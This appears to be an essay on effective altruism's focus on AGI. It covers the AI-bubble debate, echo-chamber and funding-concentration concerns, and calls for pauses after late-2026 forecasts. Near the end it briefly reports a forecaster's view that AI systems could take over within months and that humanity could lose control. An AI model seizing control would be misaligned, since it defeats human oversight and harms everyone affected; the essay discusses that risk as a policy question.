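A reader replied that "unlikely" leaves room for a 10% chance of AGI, and that this is enough to justify what effective altruists spend on it. Others answered that the work also has to help. Money for AI safety might have gone to nuclear disarmament, and some proposals for making AI safe contradict others, such as beating China to advanced AI and pausing its development, so they cannot all be good. The objection that the work may not help is better than the bubble argument, because it holds however soon AGI comes.

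So far in 2026, progress has sped up, sales have soared and forecasts have moved earlier, all of which count against the essay's prediction. But a bust is still possible, and Berger writes in a footnote to his letter that expecting past trends to continue is how bubbles form.

A bust would be weaker evidence against AGI than the essay suggests. Investors lost fortunes on internet companies in 2000, but the internet still transformed shopping and the news. But less investment would slow the growth of computing power, and so delay AGI if it depends on scale. The author expected funding for effective altruism to survive a crash. That expectation looks less safe now that Coefficient Giving and MacAskill both expect large new donations from people who own shares in AI companies.

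### Is it an echo chamber?

Both dissenting essays suggest that people in the movement accept claims about AGI because those around them do. Consistent with this, Ballan reports that highly engaged members rate AI risks higher than less engaged ones, and that people who rate these risks highly are less inclined to defer to mainstream experts. But the survey cannot show whether involvement makes people worry about AI or the reverse.

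How the field is funded and where it discusses ideas give better grounds for concern. Manifund expects Coefficient Giving to supply more than half of AI safety grants in 2026, so many researchers depend on one organisation's opinion of their work. MacAskill says that much of the movement's thinking now happens in person, in private chat channels and in unpublished documents, where outsiders cannot challenge it, and that most of its leading thinkers seem to have abandoned its public debates.

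Berger's change of mind is some evidence on the other side. He spent years inside the movement without adopting his colleagues' view of AI, and moved towards it when their predictions turned out better than his. Critics of 80,000 Hours also argued their case publicly and at length, and its staff and chief executive replied in detail.

### After the November forecasts

METR's assessment of Anthropic and the shorter forecasts that followed have led some people to switch from preparing for AGI to trying to postpone it. Paul Christiano, who had made the influential case for a slower takeoff, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

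Mowshowitz also wants more time, because he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it arrived in 2027. He considers it unlikely but realistically possible that humanity will lose control of its future that year. But he worries that some people have overreacted and now expect superintelligence in 2027 by default.

Some company leaders had begun to call for slower development before METR published its findings. Anthropic's Dario Amodei did so in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. At the end of November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI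 can get*.

A reader of *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* argued that if a pause stopped AI that would never have become dangerous, people would lose economic growth and perhaps medical discoveries for nothing. The loss would be small for a pause of two or three months but could be very large for one with no end date.
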